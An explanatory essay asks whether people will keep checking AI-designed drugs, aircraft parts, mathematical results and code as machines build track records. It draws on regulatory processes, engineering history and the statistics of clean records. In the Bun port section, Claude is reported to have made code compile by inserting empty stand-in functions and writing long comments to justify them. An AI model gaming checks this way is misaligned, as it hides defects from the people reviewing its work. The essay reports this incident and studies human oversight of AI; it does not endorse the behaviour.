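# Will humans keep checking AI-designed drugs, aircraft and scientific results once machines have a long record of success?

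## What does it mean to check a design, and who does it now?

Checking a design means examining a proposed product or result, such as a drug molecule, an aircraft part or a mathematical proof, before anyone relies on it. Until recently, people did nearly all of the proposing and checking. AI systems now do much of the proposing, and they produce molecules, shapes, proofs and computer code faster than people can check them. Some of these systems are also building a track record of successes and failures on tasks with known outcomes. If that record becomes long and good enough, the people who pay for checking will ask whether a person still needs to do it. For now, drug and aircraft regulators require a person to examine or approve a machine's output before anyone uses it.

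The mismatch in speed is clearest in mathematics. On 6 October 2026 the AI company OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from a model it had not released to the public. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that experts typically need months or years to review a major result.

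Drug discovery moves more slowly because drugs have to be tested in people. In September 2026 Insilico Medicine, a company that uses AI to find medicines, began dosing patients with rentosertib in a phase III trial, the last and largest stage of testing before approval. The drug is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Insilico says AI discovered the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and designed the molecule, according to City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part*.

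In engineering, the comparable tool is generative-design software. An engineer enters the loads, attachment points, material and weight limit, and the program returns shapes that meet those requirements. The engineering example below is a hypothetical aircraft bracket designed this way.

### Verification and validation

Engineers split checking into two jobs. Verification means checking that a design or result is correct and meets its specification. Validation means checking that it does what people need in the real world, usually through a physical test or trial. NASA's guidance for systems engineers pairs verification with the question "Was the end product realized right?" and validation with "Was the right end product realized?" In 1984 the software engineer Barry Boehm made the same distinction between building the product right and building the right product, wording that GlobalSpec's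 *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* repeats.

A design can pass verification and fail validation. If the bracket's specification lists a maximum load and weight but its writer forgot the vibration from a nearby pump, the bracket could meet the specification and still crack after a year. Similarly, a molecule can bind to TNIK as its designers intended and do nothing for patients if blocking TNIK doesn't slow the disease. Michael Levitt, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, said in Shanghai that computer models of atoms, electrons and proteins are good but that "we don't have good computer models for patients", City News Service reported. For drugs, software can therefore help much more with verification than with validation.

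Mathematics has a version of this gap too. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a formal language that lets a small program check every step. OpenAI released a Lean version of its model's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then showed that the Lean code does not match the argument in the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does contain a correct solution, but the program's check did not reveal the mismatch, and people had to find it.

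### Three kinds of check

NASA lists four methods of verification: analysis, demonstration, inspection and test. To show who does the checking, it is simpler to sort checks by whether the verdict comes from a person's judgement, a program's calculation or the behaviour of the physical thing.

A person can examine the work. A structural engineer reads the bracket's drawings and stress calculations, a referee reads a proof, and a reviewer at a drug regulator reads trial data. The check can be as simple as NASA's example of looking at a safety pin to see whether its red flag carries the words "Remove Before Flight". Reading is slow and readers miss things, but a reader can notice that the specification itself is wrong, even if nobody asked them to check it.

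A program can do the checking. Simulation software computes the stress in every part of a bracket, and the proof assistant Lean checks each step of a proof. These checks cost little to repeat, so a company can run them on every design it produces. But they cover only what somebody has put into them. If the vibration data are wrong, a stress simulation can pass a bracket that will break in use, and running it again will give the same result.

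Somebody can also run a physical experiment or trial, such as pulling the bracket until it breaks or giving the drug to patients and measuring their breathing. NASA calls testing the most resource-intensive technique. It also yields data only for the conditions the testers chose, so a bracket that survives a test at room temperature may still fail in the cold. Physical tests are hard to replace because their results do not depend on anybody's model of the bracket or the patient being right, although people still have to choose the test and read the result.

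Engineers already give past success some weight when they check a design. NASA lets them verify a product partly by its similarity to an older one with a known history. It also has them verify a design only once, however many units they build, unless the design changes. Each unit then gets a smaller set of acceptance checks for manufacturing faults.

### How many defects get through?

A machine's error rate is the share of its outputs that contain a defect that matters. A check's detection rate is the chance that it will find a defect when there is one. An escaped defect is one that passes the check and reaches use.

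Take 1,000 designs with an error rate of 2%, so that 20 of them are defective, and a check with a detection rate of 80%. The check catches 16 of the 20 and misses 4:

escaped defects = designs × error rate × (1 − detection rate) = 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.20 = 4

Of the 984 designs that pass, about 0.4% are bad, against 2% before the check. (The example leaves out false alarms, in which a check rejects a good design.)

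In practice, people see the 16 defects the check catches but not the 4 it misses. A check that finds only 10% of defects would also catch 16 if 160 of the 1,000 designs were defective, and it would miss the other 144. So a low count of known errors may mean that the machine is good or that the check is poor. To tell which, people need to measure the detection rate separately, for instance by planting known defects and counting how many the check finds.

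OpenAI's mathematics release illustrates the difficulty. One day after publishing 722 manuscripts, the company withdrew three because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. The three withdrawals give only a minimum error rate, about 0.4%, because nobody knows what share of the errors readers had found by then. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre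 errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

Accounts differ on which check caught the sign error. OpenAI credits an internal audit, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae credits outside experts. All three papers were withdrawn because of a single mistake. The formula above gives only an average, so it doesn't show the chance that many designs will fail together.

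### From proposal to approval: a drug molecule

Consider how a molecule like rentosertib would pass through the American system. (Its own phase III trial runs at Chinese sites, but the main stages are much the same.)

A program proposes the molecule, other programs score it, and chemists decide which candidates to make. This first sifting is becoming very quick. Business Today's *AI biotech without humans?* reports that a Stanford team's AI agents catalogued roughly 50,000 clinical trials in less than a week, then proposed a therapy aimed at a protein linked to lung cancer. The Stanford researchers stress that such findings still need physical experiments and, eventually, human trials.

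Those experiments start with laboratory and animal tests, which answer basic questions about safety, according to *The Drug Development Process* from the US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). These tests check the drug physically, and people then read the results. The company developing the drug must coordinate with the FDA on trial design and on permission to start and escalate human testing, as Friends of Cancer Research, an advocacy group, explains.

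Trials in people come in three phases. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, which credits the FDA for its figures, gives 20 to 100 people for phase 1, up to several hundred for phase 2, and 300 to 3,000 for phase 3. About 70% of drugs move on from the first phase, 33% from the second and 25% to 30% from the third. At these rough rates, six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter human trials get through all three phases. Companies drop some of the others for financial reasons, but all 100 had already passed animal tests and checks by people and computer programs.

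Rentosertib's phase III trial will treat 320 patients at 47 sites for 52 weeks. It is double-blind, so neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug, and its main measure is the decline in how much air a patient can breathe out. According to the law firm Daeryun Law, an independent board of experts may look at interim data during a trial like this and recommend stopping if serious risks appear. Afterwards, FDA review teams examine all the submitted data and decide whether to approve the drug.

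Biotility, a training programme at the University of Florida, explains that the FDA keeps monitoring a drug's safety after it reaches the public because complete safety information is impossible to have at the time of approval. In the terms used above, the FDA expects some defects to escape and looks for them among patients.

Drug approval depends on evidence of what the molecule does, no matter who or what designed it. Buyers of finished drug candidates take a similar view. "They don't care whether it was made using AI or by people," Insilico's co-chief executive Ren Feng said, according to City News Service.

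### From proposal to approval: an aircraft bracket

Checking the bracket takes more calculation and less trial and error than checking a drug, because engineers can predict far more about a metal part than doctors can about a patient. Generative-design software proposes the shape, a simulation computes its stresses, and the manufacturer's engineers review both. The Federal Aviation Administration's approval of the whole aircraft then covers the bracket. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides that approval process into seven phases.

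In the first phase, the manufacturer applies, and FAA staff assign a project manager and begin a risk assessment. In the second, the FAA sets the rules the aircraft must meet, adding special conditions where the design is unusual. The third phase probably matters most for the bracket. The manufacturer writes a plan stating, for each regulation, whether it will show compliance by test, analysis, inspection or simulation, and FAA staff judge whether each method is technically sound. This is when people decide whether someone will physically break a bracket or whether a calculation is enough.

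Then FAA auditors examine the factory and its quality system. In the test phase, inspectors compare built prototypes with the approved design, and the aircraft undergoes ground and flight tests. If everything is in order, the FAA issues a type certificate, which approves the design of the aircraft and "all component parts", including the bracket. A production certificate follows once the manufacturer has shown that it can build the same aircraft repeatedly. Any later major change to the approved design needs separate approval, according to the FAA's *Original Design Approval Process*.

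The person who checks the bracket for the government may work for the manufacturer. The FAA has just over 1,300 engineers, scientists, inspectors, test pilots and other specialists to oversee nearly all US civil aircraft, engines and propellers, and US law lets it delegate some of its work to authorised staff at the manufacturers. The agency says it has never let companies certify themselves and is directly involved in testing anything new. Human checking on this scale is already selective, and it still misses things. The FAA spent about five years certifying the Boeing 737 MAX, and its experts flight-tested MCAS, the flight-control software that later contributed to two fatal crashes.

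### Four ways to stop checking

"Humans will stop checking" can mean four things, and a forecast that is right about one may be wrong about another. People might stop reading designs and rely entirely on later tests, read only a sample of the designs, have a machine read them, or keep reading them but drop a physical test.

The example of 1,000 designs shows how much these differ. Suppose a person normally reads every design and finds 80% of the defects, and a physical test then finds 75% of the rest. The rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that the test is as good at finding defects the reader missed as those the reader caught.

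| Arrangement | Defects left after reading | Defects that reach use |
|---|---|---|
| A person reads every design, then a physical test | 4 | 1 |
| Nobody reads; physical test only | 20 | 5 |
| A person reads 1 design in 10, then a physical test | 18.4 | 4.6 |
| A machine reads every design and finds 90%, then a physical test | 2 | 0.5 |
| A person reads every design; no physical test | 4 | 4 |

Reading only a sample of designs is almost as bad as reading none if the aim is to catch defects, but carefully reading 100 designs out of 1,000 gives a rough estimate of the error rate in the other 900. Having a machine do the reading can reduce the number of missed defects, but only if its detection rate is higher than a person's, and somebody has to establish that.

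OpenAI's mathematics release mixed several of these arrangements. About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs, according to Infobae, so a machine had checked those. For many of the rest, serious human checking began only after publication. Experts still examine results that have Lean proofs. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how fast any algorithm can solve certain logic problems. Two of the people who had formulated the hypothesis joined a group examining the result, even though a Lean proof was already public. They wrote that their involvement was not a certification, according to SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*.

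Dropping the physical test is fundamentally different from the other three, and the table understates the difference because it treats all defects as alike. Some defects, such as a wrong idea about what causes a disease, can't be detected by a reader who holds the same idea or a program that relies on it. Del-desiran, an experimental Novartis drug for a rare muscular dystrophy, looked likely to succeed in 2026, and the company's chief executive predicted peak sales of $5 billion a year. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* recounts that the drug then missed its goal in a late-stage trial.

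## How has trust in design tools grown as they proved reliable?

People have handed design work to compilers, chip-design software, airflow simulation and protein-structure prediction, and each time had to decide how closely to check the results. Compilers are the only one of these tools whose output most people stopped inspecting without adopting a new check instead.

### Compilers

A compiler translates a program that people can read into machine code, the instructions a processor runs. IBM released its FORTRAN compiler in 1957. At the time, many programmers wrote machine-level instructions themselves and doubted that a compiler could produce code as fast as theirs, so John Backus's team at IBM worked hard to make the output efficient. Early users often read that output to check whether it was fast enough or to track down a bug.

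Nobody recorded when programmers stopped checking the machine code that compilers produced. By 1973 the developers of the Unix operating system had rewritten most of it in the high-level language C, which suggests that expert programmers trusted compilers with demanding work after about 15 years. They tested the finished program instead of reading the machine code, and those tests covered the compiler's translation as well as their own work. A popular compiler also has many users, so somebody usually finds and reports any serious defect.

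Compilers still make mistakes. Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah, in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), generated random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers and looked for differences in what the results did. They found hundreds of bugs that nobody had reported. Every compiler they tried turned some valid programs into wrong machine code without a warning. Programmers went on trusting compilers anyway, and they were probably right to, because an ordinary bug is far more likely to come from the programmer. (Aviation is stricter and asks for formal evidence, called tool qualification, before a manufacturer relies on a tool whose output nobody will check.)

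### Chip design

Chip designers describe what a circuit should do in a language much like a programming language. Synthesis software turns the description into a network of logic gates, small circuits that compute functions such as AND and OR. Designers used to draw these networks by hand. Commercial synthesis spread in the late 1980s, and at first engineers checked the result by simulating the description and the gates on the same test inputs and comparing the outputs. These tests covered very little of what a circuit could do, since a block with 100 inputs has about 10^30 possible input combinations.

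During the 1990s, equivalence-checking programs took over most of this work. Such a program pairs up the storage elements in the two versions and examines the logic that feeds each pair. Call the function in the description f and the function in the gates g. The program searches for an input x that makes them differ:

f(x) XOR g(x) = 1

XOR gives 1 when its two inputs differ. If the program proves that no such x exists, the gates match the description for every possible input. If it finds one, the engineer has an input that exposes the error.

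After roughly ten years, designers had cut back sharply on simulating gates, mainly because a second program could check each new design. The synthesis software's good record mattered less. Designers still run the checking program today because it uses few resources, and they still do some gate-level simulation, for instance to check how a chip starts up. Neither check shows whether the original description was what the customer needed.

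### Wind tunnels at Boeing

Airflow simulation, known as computational fluid dynamics (CFD), has replaced some of the physical testing of new airliner wings. Boeing used to build many candidate wings as models and blow air over them in a wind tunnel. *Validation and Minimizing CFD Uncertainty for Commercial Aircraft Applications*, by Boeing engineer Edward Tinoco (2009), shows that the number of wings tested fell from 77 for the 767, around 1980, to 11 for the 787 about 25 years later. The head of the 787 programme gave looser figures at the time, saying he expected to test "no more than a dozen" wings, compared with more than 50 for the 767 (Boeing, 2003).

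Engineers began testing designs on a computer first and sent only the promising ones to the wind tunnel. A chart from Boeing (2008) shows a sixtyfold increase in simulation runs.

The number of wings tested fell by 86%, but wind-tunnel testing for this part of the design fell by only 50%, according to the heading on Tinoco's chart. Boeing (2004) still planned more than 15,000 hours of tunnel time for the 787. The company seems to have dropped most of the tests that compared candidate wings and kept those that measured the wing it had chosen.

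Tinoco also explains how engineers came to trust the simulations. They compared computed results with tunnel data under many conditions, because a match at two or three can mislead. They also made predictions before anyone ran the test, which is a stronger check. In one international exercise, teams computed how much a new fairing between wing and body would change an aircraft's drag, and their answers disagreed. In June 2006 Tinoco presented the results again without the predictions that had a suspiciously large region of disturbed flow and odd pressures on the wing. NASA tested the model in October 2007, and its data confirmed the remaining prediction. The filtering came more than a year before the test, so nobody could have picked predictions to match its data.

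Some comparisons with test data revealed human mistakes. One Boeing team spent nearly a year trying to match data for a condition where a close match was never likely, because a tiny change in speed or angle moves the shock wave on the wing. In another case, the computed forces and pressures were inconsistent with each other, probably because somebody had entered the wrong wing twist in the computer model.

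Simulation remains less reliable where the air separates from the wing, as it can in a hard manoeuvre at very high speed. Aerospace America's *Collaboration Key to Advancing High-Confidence Design Analysis Tools for Safe, Efficient Aircraft* quotes Wahls, who helped organise the first of these drag workshops in the early 2000s, as saying that computations "are not mature enough to eliminate the need for wind tunnels".

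### AlphaFold

AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. In a blind competition in 2020, many of its predictions came close to shapes that biologists had measured but not yet published. Trust in AlphaFold grew much faster than trust in compilers had. Within about two years, biologists could look up a predicted structure for almost every catalogued protein.

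AlphaFold's predictions of protein shapes have replaced one kind of experiment in many cases. X-ray crystallography, the most common way to measure a protein's shape, captures only part of the information needed to reconstruct it. Researchers used to recover the rest with further experiments, such as soaking heavy atoms into the crystal, or by starting from a similar protein of known shape. Now they often start from an AlphaFold prediction. They still collect the X-ray data, which can contradict the prediction.

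*AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (2023), by Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues, compared AlphaFold's predictions with experimental maps of where the electrons in a crystal lie. The maps were made without using AlphaFold. Most of the predictions fitted the maps closely, but some parts that AlphaFold had marked with very high confidence did not. The version tested also left out drugs, metal ions and other molecules that can change a protein's shape. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, can include many of these.

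Biologists still do experiments. The Innovation Growth Lab, a research group, reported in 2025 that scientists who used AlphaFold deposited more new experimental protein structures than similar scientists who did not, though this may be because the busiest laboratories adopted it sooner. The larger change is probably among biologists who would never have measured a structure themselves. They accept the prediction and learn whether it was right only indirectly, from whether a later experiment works.

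### Coding agents

The best current data on trust come from software, where companies record who wrote a change, who reviewed it and whether anyone later undid it. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, is a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits code with little step-by-step instruction. By default it asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval.

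Anthropic studied how closely people supervise AI agents as they gain experience. New users ran about 20% of their sessions with full automatic approval, according to a summary posted as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, while experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is one stretch of work between a user's instructions. Anthropic interprets the results as a sign that trust builds steadily, according to the Greek Courier's copy of the study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Experienced users seem to have stopped approving every step and instead watch the agent and intervene when something looks wrong.

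Some of the rise may have other causes. Anthropic says users may be changing the default setting to suit their preferences as they get to know the product. People who distrust Claude Code may also stop using it before they count as experienced, which would leave more trusting users in the data. The longest uninterrupted runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months, and the growth was smooth across releases of new models. This suggests that users were giving existing models more autonomy, in addition to any effect of better models. Anthropic puts average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week, so people gain experience with it quickly.

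A user's settings are an informal check, but most software companies also have a formal one. A programmer submits a change as a "pull request", and a colleague reviews it before anyone merges it into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year with the help of AI. They met the target in ten months, by which time the company was labelling about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

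| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that an AI system reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that the company merged | 91% | 85% |

People at the company reviewed more code than before, but the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times. For every 100 pull requests at the start, people reviewed 89. By the end there were 310, and people reviewed about 211 of them. The number that no person reviewed therefore rose from 11 to about 99. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. A typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled.

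He and his colleagues looked for damage and found little. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code than to open a new feature. They take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They can't rule out slower harm, because these measures miss many defects and are poor guides to whether the code will be easy to maintain. The merge rate is an even weaker guide to quality, since a lenient reviewer will merge bad code too.

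Some of this change came from workload rather than trust. The company had more code than its reviewers could handle, and it kept up "by routing work around human review rather than by reviewing faster". AI review overtook human review within months of the order to double output. The reassuring figures on undone changes mostly came afterwards, so the company relaxed human review before it had a long record to rely on.

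Public code shows a similar but less clear pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Pull requests with traces of AI were typically about 8 percentage points less likely to get a human review. The gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, so a few very prolific people may account for it. Comments per thousand lines fell for all kinds of pull request, including those without any trace of AI. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of merged open-source changes that people made together with AI had no review or comment from anyone else.

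*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments than human ones, even though people merged them faster. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones drew slightly more comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging. Reviewers don't seem to approve AI code with less scrutiny than human code, but they are reading a smaller share of both.

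### The Bun port

A software developer has also described in detail how he decided to trust a very large piece of machine work. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs that has over 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 he used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig into another, Rust. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the job took 11 days and added just over a million lines. At 300 lines an hour, which is fast for careful reading, one person would need about 84 working weeks to read them. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun, so he has an interest in the project being seen as a success.

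Sumner relied mostly on tests. Bun's test suite is written in a third language, so he could run the same tests on the old program and the new one. On Linux they make nearly 1.4 million checks. He merged the new code only after every test had passed on every platform, and he confirmed that the tests were actually running. One copy of Claude wrote each piece of code, and at least two others reviewed it. The reviewers saw the change but not the writer's reasoning, and they were told to assume the change was wrong. Sumner read a lot of the code himself, side by side with the original, but much of his reviewing was checking that the AI reviewers were catching discrepancies.

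When something went wrong, Sumner usually changed the process and left the code to Claude. At one point Claude got code to compile by replacing troublesome functions with empty stand-ins, and wrote long comments to justify these workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

By July, the team knew of 19 things that worked in the old version but broke in the new one, and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Rust removes certain debugging checks from the finished program, and one of those checks contained a step that Bun needed. The new version also fixes 128 bugs from the old one. Claude Code has run on it since June, according to Sumner, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found evidence for this in his copy.

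Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, which had hardly any track record. His confidence came from the tests and from the old program, which he could use to determine how the new one should behave in almost any case. This resembles equivalence checking on chips, except that tests cover only a sample of the possible inputs, while an equivalence checker covers them all. New drugs and aircraft parts rarely have an older version that defines correct behavior in such detail.

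### Sleipner A and the bridge failures

Engineers have also trusted methods too much. In August 1991 the company Norwegian Contractors was lowering the concrete base of the Sleipner A gas platform into a fjord near Stavanger, to test it before adding the deck. A wall failed and water came in faster than the pumps could remove it. The base sank, but nobody died.

The designers had calculated the stresses with finite-element analysis, which divides a structure into small pieces and solves equations for each one. In a critical part of the walls, the pieces were too large and badly shaped. The analysis underestimated the shear stress there by almost half, so the designers put in too little steel.

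Finite-element analysis was a mature method by then, and the company had built a series of similar platforms that were standing safely in the North Sea. It's hard to know whether that record made anyone less careful. The program's general reliability could not have prevented the mistake, which was in how its users had divided this particular structure into elements. A physical test revealed the defect but destroyed the whole base.

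P. G. Sibly and A. C. Walker argued more broadly in *Structural Accidents and Their Causes* (1977) that engineers design a new type of bridge cautiously, then build longer and lighter versions as more of them stand, until an effect that was too small to matter in the early bridges brings one down. The American engineer Henry Petroski developed the idea in *Design Paradigms* (1994) and other books.

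The design of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State reflected growing trust in design tools. During the 1930s, designers of suspension bridges made decks lighter and more slender. The deck at Tacoma was so slender that the wind set it twisting, and it tore apart in November 1940, four months after opening.

The argument became famous because the bridge failures came about 30 years apart. The Dee Bridge in England collapsed in 1847, the Tay Bridge in Scotland in 1879, the Quebec Bridge in 1907 and Tacoma Narrows in 1940, and two steel box-girder bridges, in Wales and Australia, fell in 1970. That may be about how long it takes for the engineers who remember a disaster to retire.

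Five dates are very few, but a simple calculation shows how regular they are. Keep the first and last dates fixed and let the other three fall at random in the 123 years between. The chance that all four gaps are at least 28 years is

(1 − 4 × 28/123)³ ≈ 0.0007

or about 1 in 1,400. This would be impressive if somebody had chosen the bridges by a rule fixed in advance. But many other bridges fell in those years. A railway bridge at Ashtabula, Ohio, collapsed in 1876, and the Silver Bridge over the Ohio River in 1967. Adding either one to the list creates a gap of three years. There may be good reasons to leave them out, since Sibly and Walker wanted cases in which designers had stretched a familiar type, but whoever decides that already knows the dates.

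Petroski used the pattern to suggest that the next major failure would come around 2000, possibly in a cable-stayed bridge, but no such collapse occurred around then. London's Millennium Bridge swayed so badly in June 2000 that it closed two days after opening. It is a different type of bridge, a footbridge, and it didn't fall down, so it counts only under a broad definition of failure.

The 30-year cycle is therefore weak evidence. The explanation behind it, that success leads to overconfidence, is more believable, because in the Tacoma case engineers can trace how designs changed from one bridge to the next. Even so, a list of bridges that fell can't show how often this happens, since it leaves out every type of bridge that designers pushed further without a collapse.

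### After a visible mistake

People can also give up on a good tool too soon. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked participants to make forecasts, such as how well business-school students would do. The participants could earn money for accuracy, and they chose whether to bet on a person's forecasts or a statistical model's. Those who had first seen the model's forecasts next to the real outcomes, mistakes included, were less likely to choose the model, even when they had also seen it do better than the person.

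Later experiments found that this reaction depends on the setting. In 2018 the same three researchers reported that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people who hadn't seen an algorithm make mistakes often gave its advice more weight than the same advice from a person, although experienced forecasters did not. In *Watch Me Improve* (2021), Benedikt Berger and colleagues found that seeing an algorithm get better over time could offset the loss of trust. The experiments suggest that many people start out fairly trusting, lose trust when they see an error and can get it back.

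Sumner behaved more like the participants who could adjust the model. He saw Claude make many mistakes over 11 days, but he could change its instructions and watch the results improve, and he merged the code.

Mistakes can affect people's trust only if people see them. In the forecasting experiments, the researchers showed participants the right answer. A developer who automatically approves an agent's changes sees fewer of its errors than one who reads every line, so their trust in it can keep growing even if the error rate stays the same.

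## How much does a long record of success prove?

A user who rarely sees an error may trust a machine more than its record justifies. Under simple assumptions, statistics can show how much trust a clean record does justify. Suppose that people have checked n of a machine's outputs, that their checks catch every defect, and that they have found none. If the machine's error rate is p and one output's success tells you nothing about the next one's, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)^n. It falls to 5% when

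(1 − p)^n = 0.05, or p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this value of p the 95% upper bound on the error rate. For 300 clean outputs it is 0.99%, so the record supports the claim that the error rate is below 1%. A machine with a higher error rate could still produce 300 clean outputs in a row, but the chance of that is less than 5%.

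| Clean outputs | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Laplace's estimate for the next output |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 7.1% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 3.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.33% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.033% |

Cutting the upper bound on the error rate to a tenth takes ten times as many clean outputs. If one defect turns up, people need about 470 checked outputs instead of 300 to support the claim that the rate is below 1%. Whether 1% is good enough depends on the break-even error rate, below which another check costs more than the losses it prevents. A dozen successes, a number mentioned in a proposal about AI-designed drugs, can't rule out an error rate of one in five.

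The last column of the table comes from a formula by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. He treated every possible error rate, from 0 to 100%, as equally likely at first, then gave more weight to the rates that fit the record better. After n successes and no failures, the chance that the next output is defective is 1/(n + 2). For 300 clean outputs that is 1 in 302, about a third of the upper bound.

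The two numbers differ because they measure different things. The upper bound is the highest defect rate at which the machine would still have had a reasonable chance of producing this record. Laplace's estimate is the probability that the next output is defective, given his starting assumption. Someone deciding whether to use one more output needs something like Laplace's estimate, but a regulator thinking of dropping a check on thousands of future designs should care more about the upper bound.

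The chance that the error rate is below 1% depends on what people believed before they saw the record, so the calculation doesn't show that this chance is 95%. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) compares the two kinds of confidence for self-driving cars and notes that they have radically different meanings, although people base decisions on both. The two figures happen to be almost equal under Laplace's starting assumption, but they can differ widely for somebody who has good reason to expect a much better or much worse machine.

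### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators ask for far more than "below 1%". Their best-known target for a critical aircraft system is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, a manufacturer would need about 3 billion hours without such a failure to support this with flight records alone. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to fly that many hours.

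A target of one failure per billion hours is less extreme than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that, at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Each aircraft also has many critical systems, which raises the overall risk.

Ground testing doesn't solve the problem. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours on average before its first failure. Testers running 10,000 copies day and night would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure. Butler and Finelli thought budgets would rarely allow more than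 ten copies, which would raise the average wait to about 114,000 years.

They also asked whether testers could save time by fixing each bug as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the share of inputs that caused a failure was 98% after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take around 340,000 years. Bugs that cause frequent failures turn up early, and those that remain take longer to find because they rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

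Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what a clean record predicts for someone who starts with no opinion about a system. If the system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, it has an even chance of running for another 1,000. To get even odds on a billion hours, people would have to watch it work for a billion hours. They conclude that anyone who can test for only 1,000 hours, but wants even odds on a million, essentially has to start the test already believing that the system will run for a million hours without failing.

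### What people knew beforehand

Passengers fly in computer-controlled aircraft, so certifiers must be relying on something besides the record. Later work makes this other basis explicit using Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a belief and updates it as evidence comes in. But few assessors can defend a detailed starting belief about software that almost never fails. With a method called conservative Bayesian inference, they need to state only one or two claims they can defend, and then they calculate the worst prediction consistent with those claims.

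Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, start from the chance, F, that the software contains no dangerous fault at all. Faultless software never fails, however long people use it. If the software does have a fault, suppose it fails with chance q on each use. After n uses without a failure, the chance of getting through m more is

[F + (1 − F)(1 − q)^(n+m)] / [F + (1 − F)(1 − q)^n]

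Nobody knows q, the chance that faulty software fails on any one use, so the calculation uses the value that gives the lowest confidence. That value is neither large nor tiny, because a large q would probably have exposed the fault already and a tiny q is unlikely to cause a failure in the next m uses. If the software has run n times without failure, an assessor who began 50% sure that it was faultless can be at least 83% sure that the next n uses will also be free of failures. One who began 90% sure can be at least 97% sure.

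In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini hypothesize that aircraft certification already works roughly by making short-term predictions and renewing them as flights accumulate, even if nobody writes down the numbers. An aircraft type may make 100 million flights or more in its lifetime, but it makes only about 1,000 test flights before approval. That is too few to support a prediction for the whole lifetime, but it can be enough for the first six months, when only a few aircraft are flying. The flights in those months add to the record, which then supports a prediction for the next six months with a larger fleet. Rushby and his colleagues proposed asking certifiers whether they found this explanation plausible.

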